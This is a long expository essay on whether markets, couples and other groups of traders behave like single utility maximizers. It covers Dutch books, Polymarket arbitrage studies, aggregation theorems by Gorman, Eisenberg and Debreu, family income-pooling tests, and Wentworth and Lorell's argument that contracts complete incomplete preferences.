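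The traders so far have had stable preferences, but many people plan to save next month and then spend when the month comes. Economists usually call a money pump against such a person a *Dutch book*. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) studies an economy of consumers whose tastes can change from one period to the next and who may be wrong about how they will behave later. It proves that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

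Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with three days of consumption. On the first day, the consumer cares twice as much about today as about either of the other days:

ln c₁ + ½ (ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Here c₁ is the amount consumed on day 1, and so on. The consumer expects to treat days 2 and 3 equally when day 2 comes, but will then care twice as much about day 2 as about day 3. The table shows what happens to a consumer who starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3.

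| | One seller sets the terms | Many sellers compete |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single seller moves consumption from day 2 to day 3, then back, and takes a cut each time. The consumer ends up with less on every day. In the competitive market, the consumer also changes their mind but returns to where they started. Laibson notes that even the single seller could not money-pump a consumer who correctly predicted their own behaviour.

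Competition helps because a trade at market prices doesn't change the value of what someone holds. In this example, a unit costs the same whichever day it is for, so the competitive consumer always holds 6 units' worth. These trades can't leave the consumer with less for one day and no more for the others, because that bundle would be worth less than 6. The single seller doesn't have to trade at these prices, and the holdings of a consumer who trades with that seller fall to about 5.83 and then 5.67.

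This explanation assumes that prices don't change between trades and that the consumer never throws wealth away. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the conditions that Laibson and Yariv used. Consumers must know current and future prices, and those prices must stay fixed. Their utilities must be *time-separable*, meaning that each is a sum of one amount per period, so consumption in one period doesn't affect the value of consumption in another. More consumption must always be better, with each extra unit worth less than the one before.

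Laibson and Yariv also constructed a case in which separability fails and a Dutch book appears. In period 1, the consumer cares only about consumption in period 3. In period 2, the same consumer's utility is

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, every unit costs 1, and the consumer reaches period 2 without having consumed anything. With wealth of 0.5, they spend it all on period 3. With wealth of 0.75, they spend 0.5 on period 2 and only 0.25 on period 3. So a consumer with 0.75 who can foresee this does better, from the point of view of period 1, by throwing a third of it away.

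Separability is sufficient to rule out Dutch books in equilibrium, but it isn't necessary. Selden and Wei identified consumers whose tastes change and whose utilities are not separable, but who buy exactly what a person with one unchanging utility function would buy. They proved that economies of such consumers also have an equilibrium without Dutch books.

### What competition does not prevent

Avoiding a Dutch book is a fairly weak requirement. Laibson gives another example in which the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days, and competitive trading leaves them with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a Dutch book, because they have more on the first day, but each day's self prefers the original amounts. The day-1 self gains half a unit on day 1 but dislikes losing half a unit on day 3 even more, and the other two selves get nothing in return for that loss.

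You can think of this person as three traders who don't follow the unanimity rule. Whoever is in charge on a given day can trade away goods meant for a later day, and the later self can't veto the trade. The proof for Alice and Bob therefore doesn't apply, and only the market prices protect the total.

Luttmer and Mariotti found a related limit for consumers with separable but inconsistent preferences who trade in a sequence of markets. For almost all starting endowments, the result is Pareto-efficient as judged at the first date only if preferences are locally *homothetic*, which roughly means that a slightly richer consumer buys the same mix of goods in larger amounts.

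Yariv and Laibson (2004) found in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the same work, that trading costs also make Dutch books plausible, but only against people who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

### Arbitrage in real markets

*Arbitrage* is taking a certain profit from inconsistent prices, and prediction markets are a good place to measure it. On Polymarket, a betting site that runs on a blockchain, a YES share pays $1 if an outcome happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, so one of each is always worth $1. If one person sells YES for 45 cents and another sells NO for 50 cents, someone who buys both makes 5 cents. The sellers are like Alice and Bob, since they could have combined their shares and split the 5 cents themselves.

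Estimates of how much traders make this way differ enormously. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) covers bets that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025. The researchers calculated average prices from completed trades and looked for inconsistencies. Of 17,218 possible outcomes, 7,051 had at least one moment when a YES share and a NO share together appeared to cost less than they would pay out. The researchers estimated that traders had made about $40 million from arbitrage of all kinds.

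In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) found only $291,424 over the same period. They counted a profit only when they could trace how the trader had locked it in, either by buying a set of shares and converting it through Polymarket's own software within about ten seconds, or by assembling a complete set within ten minutes. Saguillo and colleagues had grouped purchases up to 950 blockchain blocks (roughly half an hour) apart, and had allowed sets that were missing unlikely outcomes. Someone who buys two shares half an hour apart may have changed their mind, so the $40 million probably includes a lot of ordinary betting.

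Gebele and colleagues also left out gaps between the YES and NO prices of a single outcome. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 45 cents as an offer to sell NO at 55, so the two lists of offers should always match. They checked more than 308 million messages from one week in May 2026 and found only 20 mismatches, which they attributed to glitches in the data feed. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), by Cheng, Yang and Zou, also used lists of standing offers, and according to Gebele and colleagues it counted a few of these gaps as real opportunities.

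Gebele and colleagues estimated arbitrage profits of $1.12 million over their whole sample, which included 259 million trades on the site's current system. A small number of accounts made most of that profit. The total excludes $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes in December 2025, which looked more like coordinated transfers than arbitrage. The typical profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, as you would expect if more traders were competing for the same opportunities.

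How quickly a mispricing closes seems to depend on how easily traders can collect the profit. In a race with three candidates, NO shares on the first two pay the same as $1 plus a YES share on the third. Polymarket lets traders convert the NO shares into the other bundle immediately, but not the reverse. If the NO shares are cheaper, a trader can buy and convert them, but if they are more expensive, the trader usually has to tie up money until the race is over. In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing in the direction that traders could convert and 2,098 in the other. Of the 624 episodes whose duration they examined, more than half lasted at least 50 minutes, while most of the rest closed within seconds.

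Both estimates are small compared with the more than $3.7 billion that people traded on Polymarket during the 2024 elections. $40 million is about 1% of that, and $291,424 is less than a hundredth of 1%. But these studies can only detect gaps between prices for equivalent bets, so they would miss a case like Alice and Bob's at the start, where two people value the same goods differently and never post an offer.

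## When a group has a single utility function

Alice and Bob's market has no utility function over its totals that holds for every distribution of wealth, but some groups have one. Economists have found several conditions that produce one, each limiting either how much the members' tastes differ or how wealth moves between them.

Most of this work is about *demand*, the amounts a group buys when it can trade with the outside world at fixed prices. In the usual sense, a group has a *representative agent* if a single imagined utility maximizer with the group's total wealth would buy the same total amounts as the group at every set of prices.

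### When it doesn't matter who gets the next dollar

If total demand depends only on total wealth, then moving a dollar from Alice to Bob cannot change what they buy in total. The utilities from the crate example violate this condition, because Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one-third. Moving a dollar from her to him therefore shifts about 33 cents of spending from peppers to mushrooms.

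The economist William Gorman worked out in 1953 and 1961 which preferences pass this test. His condition concerns *indirect utility*, the highest utility a person can reach with a given wealth at given prices. For each member i it must take the form

vᵢ = aᵢ(prices) + b(prices) × wealthᵢ

The term a can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. How someone spends an extra dollar depends only on b, so all members spend it the same way, however rich they are. Adding up the members' utilities gives the sum of the a terms plus b times total wealth, which is the indirect utility of a single person who holds all the group's wealth.

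People with different tastes can satisfy this condition. Suppose Alice now needs 20 peppers before anything else is of use to her, and Bob needs 20 mushrooms:

Alice: √((p − 20) × m)

Bob: √(p × (m − 20))

Once they have covered these needs, both spend half of what remains on each good. If a mushroom costs q peppers and we measure wealth w in peppers, their indirect utilities are

Alice: −10/√q + w/(2√q)

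Bob: −10√q + w/(2√q)

The terms in w are identical, so Gorman's condition holds, and the group's utility function over its totals is √((P − 20) × (M − 20)). If the group has 100 of each good, accepting 50 peppers for 36 of its mushrooms would lower the product under the root from 6,400 to 5,720, so the group refuses, whichever member is richer. Accepting 70 peppers for the same mushrooms would raise the product to 6,600, so the group accepts. In every efficient allocation, the two members' utilities add up to the group's utility, so whenever the group's utility rises, they can divide the gain without either of them losing.

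This works only while Alice and Bob can both afford their needs. If the condition has to hold down to zero wealth, nobody can have such needs, and all members must have the same tastes.

According to Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, economists have known a version of this condition since Giovanni Antonelli's work of 1886, and surveys of household spending give strong evidence against it. Rich and poor people spend an extra dollar differently, and so do people with the same income. A looser approach lets total demand depend on total wealth and a single measure of inequality. This allows for differences between rich and poor, but it still requires people to have very similar tastes.

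### Utility linear in money

A well-known special case of Gorman's condition is *quasi-linear* utility, where each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however many dollars a person already has. For example:

Alice: dollars + 10√m

Bob: dollars + 20√m

If Alice and Bob own 100 mushrooms between them, the efficient division gives 20 to Alice and 80 to Bob, regardless of who has more money. The group's utility is its total dollars plus about 22.4√M, where M is its total number of mushrooms. Selling 36 mushrooms would lower Alice's utility by about $9 and Bob's by about $36, so the group accepts any offer above $44.72 and shares out the money.

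When utility is measured in dollars, one person's utility can be compared with another's. But a person with quasi-linear utility who inherits a fortune buys no more mushrooms than before, which Chiappori and Ekeland call unrealistic. They describe a broader version for groups that share some goods, but it also has strange consequences. Parents would have to agree about everything from housing to their children's education, and could disagree only about who gets the money.

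### Fixed shares of income

Alice and Bob's original utilities fail Gorman's test, but they are homothetic: twice the wealth buys twice as much of everything. Eisenberg (1958), in *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, proved that any group of people with homothetic tastes has a single utility function if each person's income is fixed. For given totals, it is the largest value of

β₁ log u₁ + β₂ log u₂ + … + βₙ log uₙ

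that the group can reach by dividing the goods among its members. Here β₁ is the first member's share of total income, and u₁ measures that member's utility on a scale where doubling their goods doubles the number.

The shares serve as weights because they balance the effects of a transfer. On this scale, a person who loses 1% of their income loses 1% of their utility. A dollar is 1% of Alice's income if she has $100 and 2% of Bob's if he has $50. Her weight is twice his, so moving a dollar between them leaves the weighted sum unchanged, to a first approximation. The market's division therefore maximizes the sum.

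If Alice has a share s of the income, her and Bob's group utility works out as

(1 + s) log P + (2 − s) log M

When s is 1, this is Alice's utility function, apart from its scale, and when s is 0 it is Bob's. When Alice and Bob have equal incomes, it ranks totals as Carol does, so a shopkeeper who recorded only their total purchases could not tell them from Carol.

The combined consumer may not resemble anyone in the group. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, consider people who each want only one good. If someone with 40% of the income buys only peppers and someone with 60% buys only mushrooms, their total demand is the same as that of one person who likes a mixture and always spends 40% of their income on peppers and the rest on mushrooms.

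Eisenberg's result is also limited to predicting what a group will buy at fixed prices. It doesn't predict how the group will answer a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the earlier example, Carol accepted 360 peppers for 50 mushrooms, while Alice and Bob, with the same totals, refused. Yet the same utility function describes demand in both histories, because Alice and Bob had equal wealth.

This is because the group's utility function assumes that income shares stay equal after the trade. Alice would then have 420 peppers and 13.3 mushrooms, and gain 0.19 in utility. Bob would have 210 peppers and 26.7 mushrooms, and lose 0.17. The combined consumer is better off, but Alice can't fully compensate Bob and still come out ahead, so the trade fails under the unanimity rule.

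### Redistribution by an agreed rule

Samuelson looked at groups that redistribute goods among their members, with the family as his main example. Suppose the members agree on a function W that combines their utilities into one number, and they always divide their goods to make W as large as possible. The group then has the utility function

U(totals) = the largest W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) that any division of the totals allows

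Continual redistribution needs no restriction on tastes. Samuelson's alternative, as Lemieux explains, requires everyone to have the same homothetic preferences. Varian (1981), in *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand*, extends the idea of continual redistribution to governments that can't redistribute money directly. Under certain conditions, if such a government continually maximizes a fixed W through instruments such as commodity or income taxes, the economy's demand also looks like one consumer's.

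Alice and Bob might agree to maximize the sum of their utilities. They would then give Alice two-thirds of the peppers and one-third of the mushrooms, whatever the totals, and the group would prefer whichever totals have the larger product P × M. Starting from 100 of each, it would accept 57 peppers for 36 mushrooms, because 157 × 64 is 10,048, which is more than 10,000. A market with the same starting allocation would require about 60 peppers. The trade lowers Bob's utility by about 0.10 and raises Alice's by slightly more, but Bob has agreed to the rule and has no veto.

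This group gets its utility function by giving up the unanimity rule for individual trades. It also no longer matters which member brings in the goods. If Alice earns a dollar more and Bob a dollar less, the group's sharing rule cancels the difference. Economists call this *income pooling*, and they can test for it in real families.

### Why efficient groups maximize a weighted sum

The sum of utilities is one possible choice of W. Many others are available, and a simple theorem connects them to Pareto efficiency.

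Plot Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, and mark every pair of utilities that some allocation can give them. Suppose the marked region is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Now pick an efficient allocation. The points that are better for both people form a quadrant above and to the right of it, and this quadrant doesn't overlap the region, or the allocation would not be efficient. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them. Here the line passes through the chosen allocation, and no attainable point lies beyond it. The line has an equation of the form

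μ₁u₁ + μ₂u₂ = constant

so the allocation gives the largest attainable value of that weighted sum. Neither weight can be negative, because making both people better off never moves a point back across the line.

The region is convex if people can divide the goods as finely as they like and each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. Averaging two allocations then gives each person at least the average of their two utilities. (This takes for granted that they can throw goods away.)

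Without convexity, an efficient option may not maximize any weighted sum of the members' utilities. Suppose the pizza committee's only options are pepperoni, with utilities (1, 0), mushroom, with (0, 1), and a bland compromise, with (0.4, 0.4). The compromise is efficient because switching to either of the others hurts one member. But if the weights add up to 1, one of them is at least a half, so pepperoni or mushroom scores at least 0.5, while the compromise scores 0.4. Allowing coin flips, including weighted ones, makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex, and a fair flip between pepperoni and mushroom is then better than the compromise for both members.

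In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed how to find the weights for a competitive market. At market prices, each trader buys every good until its *marginal utility*, the utility that one more unit would add, is proportional to its price:

marginal utility to trader i = λᵢ × price

Here λᵢ is the utility that trader i would get from one more dollar. If we weight each trader's utility by 1/λᵢ, the weighted marginal utility of every good equals its price for every trader. No small transfer of goods between traders can then raise the weighted sum of their utilities, so the market allocation maximizes that sum.

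An extra dollar usually adds less utility for a rich trader than for a poor one, so wealth brings weight. For Alice and Bob, λ is inversely proportional to wealth, and the weights are simply their shares of the total. If Alice has a share s, the market's allocation maximizes

s × (Alice's utility) + (1 − s) × (Bob's utility)

These weights are the hidden state in Wentworth's argument. Whoever has the crate has a weight of nearly 1. An observer who knew the weights would know whether the market would accept the offer of 50 peppers, even without knowing exactly who held what.

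The theorem guarantees some set of weights for each efficient allocation, but the weights can change with the next trade, so an efficient market need not have a single utility function. When an outsider overpays for ten mushrooms, for instance, whoever keeps the profit gains weight. Ordinary trading doesn't keep the weights constant, though a contract could. New evidence can also shift them if traders disagree about probabilities.

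Chiappori and Ekeland point out that the weights depend on the scale of each person's utility, so they don't measure power in any absolute sense. A weight of 0.7 against 0.3 doesn't show that one member has more power than the other, but a change in the weights can show a shift in power if the scales stay the same.

### Total demand can look like almost anything

Most people earn their income by selling things, including their labour, so their shares of total income change with prices, and Eisenberg's result no longer holds. Suppose Dana owns 100 mushrooms and cooks a dish that takes 3 mushrooms and 1 pepper. Erik owns 100 peppers, and his dish takes 3 peppers and 1 mushroom. Each wants to cook as many dishes as possible, and both can trade with the outside world at posted prices.

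| Price of a mushroom | Dana's dishes | Erik's dishes | What the two hold after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 peppers | 28.6 | 20 | 88.6 peppers, 105.7 mushrooms |
| ½ pepper | 20 | 28.6 | 105.7 peppers, 88.6 mushrooms |

Between them, they buy mushrooms when the price is high and sell them when it is low. No single maximizer would do this. At the higher price, the pair could have afforded the second set of totals with peppers to spare, and at the lower price they could have afforded the first, so a utility function would have to rank each set above the other.

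Both cooks have homothetic tastes, so if their shares of income were fixed, together they would act as if they were maximizing a single utility function. But their shares change with the price of mushrooms. Dana, who wants mushrooms more, has two-thirds of the wealth when a mushroom costs 2 peppers and one-third when it costs half a pepper, so her tastes get more weight when the price is high.

Hugo Sonnenschein raised the general problem in the early 1970s, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu solved a central version of it in 1974. They studied *excess demand*, which is what a group wants to hold at given prices minus what it already owns. It has three obvious properties: it changes continuously with prices, the value of purchases equals the value of sales, and only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that no other properties carry over from individuals to groups. For any rule with these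 three properties, there is a group of ordinary utility maximizers, with no more members than there are goods, whose excess demand follows that rule at all prices not too close to zero.

Making the members more alike doesn't help much. Mantel showed in 1976 that the result still holds if everyone has homothetic tastes. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that total demand can still follow any such rule when everyone has identical preferences and nearly equal incomes, as Kirman describes in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992).

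This result is strong, but it doesn't make markets exploitable. Once Dana and Erik have traded at the higher price, each holds ingredients in exactly the right proportions, and neither wants to trade at the lower price. The two rows of the table show alternative histories, as in the crate example.

The theorem also implies little about typical economies. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if everyone has the same tastes and there are fewer people at each higher level of income, total demand for a good always falls when its price rises, even though an individual's might not. He and others later found support for this pattern in British and French data on family spending.

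Another way around this problem is to observe who owns what as well as prices. According to Chiappori and Ekeland, Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory makes testable predictions about how prices respond when individuals' holdings change. If an observer sees only the total holdings, the theory again rules out no price behavior, as one would expect if the distribution of wealth is hidden state.

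### A representative whom everyone disagrees with

Kirman argues that even if a group has a representative agent, whose purchases match the group's at every price, we can't use the agent's preferences to judge what is good for the group. He cites an example by Michael Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of total income and tastes similar to Alice's and Bob's. The representative agent prefers one situation to another, but both people prefer the second.

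Under Gorman's or Eisenberg's conditions, the group's utility is a sum of the members' utilities or of their logarithms, so it must rise if everyone's does. In Jerison's example it can fail to rise, because his representative only has to match total purchases. Jerison assumes that the group's demand has a utility function and criticizes how economists use it, so his example doesn't support the claim that markets have none.

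Kirman's complaint about predictions is closer to Wentworth's point. A representative fitted to an economy before a policy change may no longer fit afterwards, because the change affects some people more than others. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) found this problem in a simulated economy where people could not insure themselves fully or choose their working hours freely. To explain the simulated totals as one household's decisions, they would have had to give it a utility function that was unstable or had the wrong shape, which they note is also a common finding with American data. To someone who saw only the totals, shifting weights would look like a changing utility function, though the imperfect markets in the simulation may also have prevented some mutually beneficial trades.

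### What economists mean by "representative agent"

The title of Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, sounds like a proof of Wentworth's original claim. It is much narrower. They describe each person by a utility function V(x; a), where x is what the person has and a is a trait such as patience or aversion to risk. A representative agent is then a person with some trait ā for whom

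V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā) = λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ)

for every possible allocation, where the λs are fixed weights that add up to 1. They prove that this is possible only if utility is a constant times the person's goods, plus a term that depends on the trait.

This is because moving peppers from Alice to Bob without changing the weighted average on the left must also leave the right-hand side unchanged. This has to hold however many peppers each of them has, so the value of one more pepper can never fall as someone gets more.

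Alice and Bob fail this condition. If she has 67 peppers and 33 mushrooms and he has the reverse, their utilities add up to about 5.17. If they swap bundles, the sum drops to 4.87 with the same totals, so no function of the totals can equal the sum in both cases. But competent traders would not stay at the second allocation. The two theorems don't conflict, because Eisenberg's covers only the allocation that the market reaches, where Carol does represent Alice and Bob if their incomes are equal.

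Jackson and Yariv also require the representative to be the same type of person as the members, which matters when the members share one outcome. Their example is people whose relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, stays the same however much is at stake. Take two people with values of 0.2 and 0.8, and average their utilities for a shared reward. The average has a risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is 1 unit but only about 0.24 when it is 100, because the bolder member's utility responds more to large rewards. The pair still has a utility function, but its risk aversion isn't constant, so by this definition no representative exists. Jackson and Yariv note that a representative does exist for shared outcomes if it can have any concave utility function, meaning one where each extra unit adds less than the last.

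Here are the main versions of the idea side by side.

| Version | What the single agent must match | When it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Gorman | Total demand, for every distribution of wealth | Everyone spends the next dollar the same way |
| Eisenberg | Total demand, for one set of income shares | Everyone has homothetic tastes |
| Samuelson | Total demand after redistribution | The group keeps maximizing one agreed W |
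| Jackson and Yariv | A weighted sum of utilities, for every allocation of private goods | Utility is linear in goods |

Thomas Kwa and Ryan Kidd reviewed this literature to see whether it supported Wentworth's claim. Kwa reported that they had found no general proof that a market lacks any coherent utility function. They thought the theorems of Gorman and of Jackson and Yariv assumed too much about the function's form. Someone who wants to know whether inexploitable systems must be maximizers should assume only that the system's choices are consistent, and allow its utility function to depend on who has what. Economists mostly have other purposes, such as simplifying a model or measuring welfare.

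Kwa's reading seems right. The negative theorems rule out utility functions over totals or of a particular type, and Soares had already switched from totals to allocations. The theorems leave open whether a group of traders would settle on one fixed set of weights.

### Families as a test

Family members should find it easier than strangers in a market to act as if they had a single utility function, because they know one another well, deal with one another for years and can easily do each other favours. If they follow an agreed rule of Samuelson's kind, it should not matter which member receives the family's income.

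A British reform of the late 1970s gave economists a way to test income pooling, the idea that a family's spending doesn't depend on which parent receives the money. The government replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly gone to fathers through their pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales used a national survey to compare families' spending before and after the change. They reported in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothing had risen relative to spending on men's. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in fashion or in women's earnings, but Chiappori and Ekeland judge the overall evidence against income pooling to be strong.

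Another test uses prices. Suppose the price of peppers rises by a cent, and the family receives just enough extra money to make up for it. Then suppose the price of mushrooms rises by a cent instead, with the same kind of compensation. If the family maximizes a single fixed utility function, the change in its mushroom purchases in the first case must equal the change in its pepper purchases in the second. Economists call this *Slutsky symmetry*.

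In 1998, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori studied families that are efficient but whose members' weights can change. A price change alters what such a family can afford, and it may also shift the balance of weight between the members, perhaps because one of them earns a living from the good in question. Only the effect on affordability is symmetric. In a couple, the balance can only shift toward one partner or the other, so all departures from symmetry must come from changes along that single dimension.

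In mathematical terms, put the compensated effects of every price on every good into a square table S. For an efficient family with H decision makers,

S = a symmetric table + a table of rank at most H − 1

The *rank* of a table is the number of independent patterns in it, so the model allows a couple one pattern of asymmetry and a single person none. The couple's model can therefore be refuted, but only with enough goods, because any departure from symmetry fits it automatically when there are four or fewer.

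Browning and Chiappori ran the test on Canadian surveys of family spending, and several other teams have done similar work. In Chiappori and Ekeland's summary of the results, the data strongly reject symmetry for families with more than one member, but not for people who live alone. For couples, the data do not reject the model of efficient decisions with movable weights. Some researchers have also used the number of patterns to estimate how many family members make the decisions.

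As Kirman warns, any test of a single-maximizer model also tests everything else the researcher has assumed, so a rejection might mean only that the demand equations were wrong. But the same method does not reject the model for single people, which suggests that the model fails for families because they contain several people. The support for efficient bargaining is weaker, since a model that allows more patterns is harder to reject.

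If these findings hold up, couples do not act on one fixed utility function over the goods they buy. They may still waste nothing on any given day, because a couple can divide its goods efficiently under whatever weights it gives each partner's preferences at the time. Any loss would come from letting those weights change over time. If two partners could have insured each other against changes in their bargaining power, and both would have preferred to, they have missed a gain.

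## Whether the traders will contract their way to a single utility function

In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth illustrates his claim that markets pass up certain gains with two offers to Alice and Bob:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. Alice could then give Bob one pepper, leaving each of them a pepper better off.

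Wentworth called this a theorem. Soares replied that it might be a theorem about the traders in economics textbooks, but that clever traders who really wanted more peppers would accept both offers and even things out afterwards.

The traders wouldn't need to be very clever to find a suitable contract. Suppose Alice and Bob have already traded with each other as much as they want, so that a mushroom is worth the same number of peppers, m, to both. The first offer is then worth about 2m − 1 peppers to the pair, and the second about 3 − 2m. These values add up to 2, so at least one is positive. If m is 3, for example, Bob can pay Alice 2 peppers to accept the first offer, and both benefit. A market that refuses both offers has failed to make an ordinary internal trade, much as Alice and Bob had when the middleman found them.

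Soares had another example for traders who can't pay each other. Alice and Bob know that they will get one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. If they wait to see the offer, whoever stands to lose the dollar will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an expected gain of

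½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1 = $499,999.50

Soares claimed only that capable agents would contract their way to a single utility function. He agreed that many existing systems are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps, and that no argument would make the pancreas and the thalamus trade energy with each other.

A market can take every certain gain and still have no single utility function. Alice and Bob can compensate each other for every trade, and their market will still behave as it did in the crate example, accepting 50 peppers for 36 mushrooms if Alice is rich and refusing if Bob is. To change that, they need an agreement about the crate itself.

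### Sharing the crate in advance

Suppose Alice and Bob each have one pepper and one mushroom, and the crate of 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms is equally likely to go to either of them. Alice's utility would be about 3 with the crate and 0 without it, so her expected utility is about 1.5, as is Bob's.

Before the crate arrives, the traders could agree to pool everything and always divide it to maximize the sum of their utilities. Each would then be certain of a utility of about 2.6. As before, a pair with this rule prefers the totals with the larger product. Trading 36 mushrooms for 50 peppers would lower the product from 10,404 to 10,032, so they would refuse regardless of who received the crate. The agreement fixes the members' weights in the group's weighted sum of utilities, so the hidden state no longer affects which trades they accept.

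This arrangement is insurance. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell, has the alternative title "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Economists call a market complete if people can buy and sell claims on any event, including who gets a crate.

A contract can stop a market's preferences from depending on what happens after the traders sign it, but the preferences will still depend on what happened before. Once Alice has the crate, for example, she will sign only a contract that leaves her nearly everything. Such a contract can still give the market a fixed utility function, but that function will be almost entirely hers. If Bob had received the crate instead, the function would have been almost entirely his.

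### John, David and the pizza

Wentworth returned to the question after Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. The argument he then made with Lorell uses neither crates nor money. They describe it as an intuitive version that they hope someone else will make rigorous.

John and David share one pizza. From time to time someone offers to replace it with another, chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are:

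| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

As a pair, they therefore rank pepperoni above mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. No utility function can represent these preferences. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*.

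Suppose John promises not to veto changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto changes from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. They will sometimes give up mushroom for anchovy and sometimes anchovy for pepperoni. If these trades happen equally often, the pair gets the same amount of anchovy as before, but more pepperoni and less mushroom, which both prefer.

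But if one kind of offer is much more common, John or David could lose by the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the promises random. When John and David sign, a lottery decides whether each has to give up his veto.

Suppose the pizza starts as mushroom or anchovy with equal probability. John and David then get one offer, which is anchovy with probability ¼ and pepperoni with probability ¾.

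Without a contract, they keep an anchovy pizza whatever they are offered. They trade a mushroom pizza for pepperoni but not for anchovy, so they end up with mushroom ½ × ¼ = ⅛ of the time. The table compares these results with those under two contracts.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | ⅛ | ⅜ | ½ | 1.875 | 2.375 |
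| Both always give up their vetoes | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John always does, David with probability ⅓ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 2 | 2.5 |

David wouldn't sign the contract in the second row, because offers of pepperoni are so common that he would lose too much anchovy. With the lottery, anchovy is as likely as it was without a contract, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. John and David each gain 0.125.

The same method works for other probabilities. If anchovy would be rarer when both always give up their vetoes than it was without a contract, the contract can reduce the probability that David gives up his. If anchovy would be more common, the contract can reduce John's probability instead. The amount of anchovy changes smoothly with these probabilities, so some setting brings it back to its original level.

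A longer series of offers complicates this, because having pepperoni instead of mushroom may change which later offers the pair accepts. Wentworth and Lorell think these effects will generally be good for both members if each values a pizza partly for what it can lead to. John and David must also agree on how likely each offer is, and real traders often disagree about that.

### Why the contracts lead to a utility function

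This shows that a group with strongly incomplete preferences can gain from a contract. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function.

The proof puts two options in the same group if the agent doesn't rank them against each other. This grouping could fail only if the agent left Y unranked against both X and Z but preferred X to Z. That would be strong incompleteness, which is ruled out.

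Suppose the agent prefers an option in one group to an option in another, say pepperoni to mushroom. Let onion be another option in mushroom's group. The agent must rank pepperoni against onion, or the two would be in the same group. It can't prefer onion to pepperoni, because it would then also prefer onion to mushroom, and it doesn't rank those two. So it prefers pepperoni to onion. By the same reasoning, it prefers everything in pepperoni's group to everything in mushroom's group. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

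David has a two-thirds chance of keeping his veto after his lottery with John. The pair then doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni, but it prefers both to mushroom. Utilities of 3 for sausage, 2 for anchovy and pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 0 for cheese describe everything it does.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the members can gain from further contracts until no such preferences remain. At that point, the group is a utility maximizer.

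This depends on which options are available. Suppose a new shop sells a pepperoni pizza with extra cheese, which both John and David like slightly more than ordinary pepperoni. If David still has his veto, he won't swap anchovy for the new pizza either. The pair doesn't rank anchovy against either kind of pepperoni, so its preferences are strongly incomplete again. A contract completes the group's preferences only over the options the traders considered when they wrote it, and each new option may require another contract.

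### Short-sighted trades and far-sighted contracts

John and David sign a contract purely for the sake of the future, even though they ignore the future whenever they consider an offer. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, and one of their replies is that somebody or something else may look ahead instead. A designer could choose a short-sighted system's preferences in advance, and evolution or AI training could have a similar effect.

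Their other reply is to let the members look ahead when they trade. If many vegetarians want to swap sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza becomes valuable to people who don't care for mushrooms. Its value falls as time runs out, or if fewer vegetarians turn up than expected. A sensible contract therefore has to specify how to respond to events, and can't just be a fixed ranking of pizzas.

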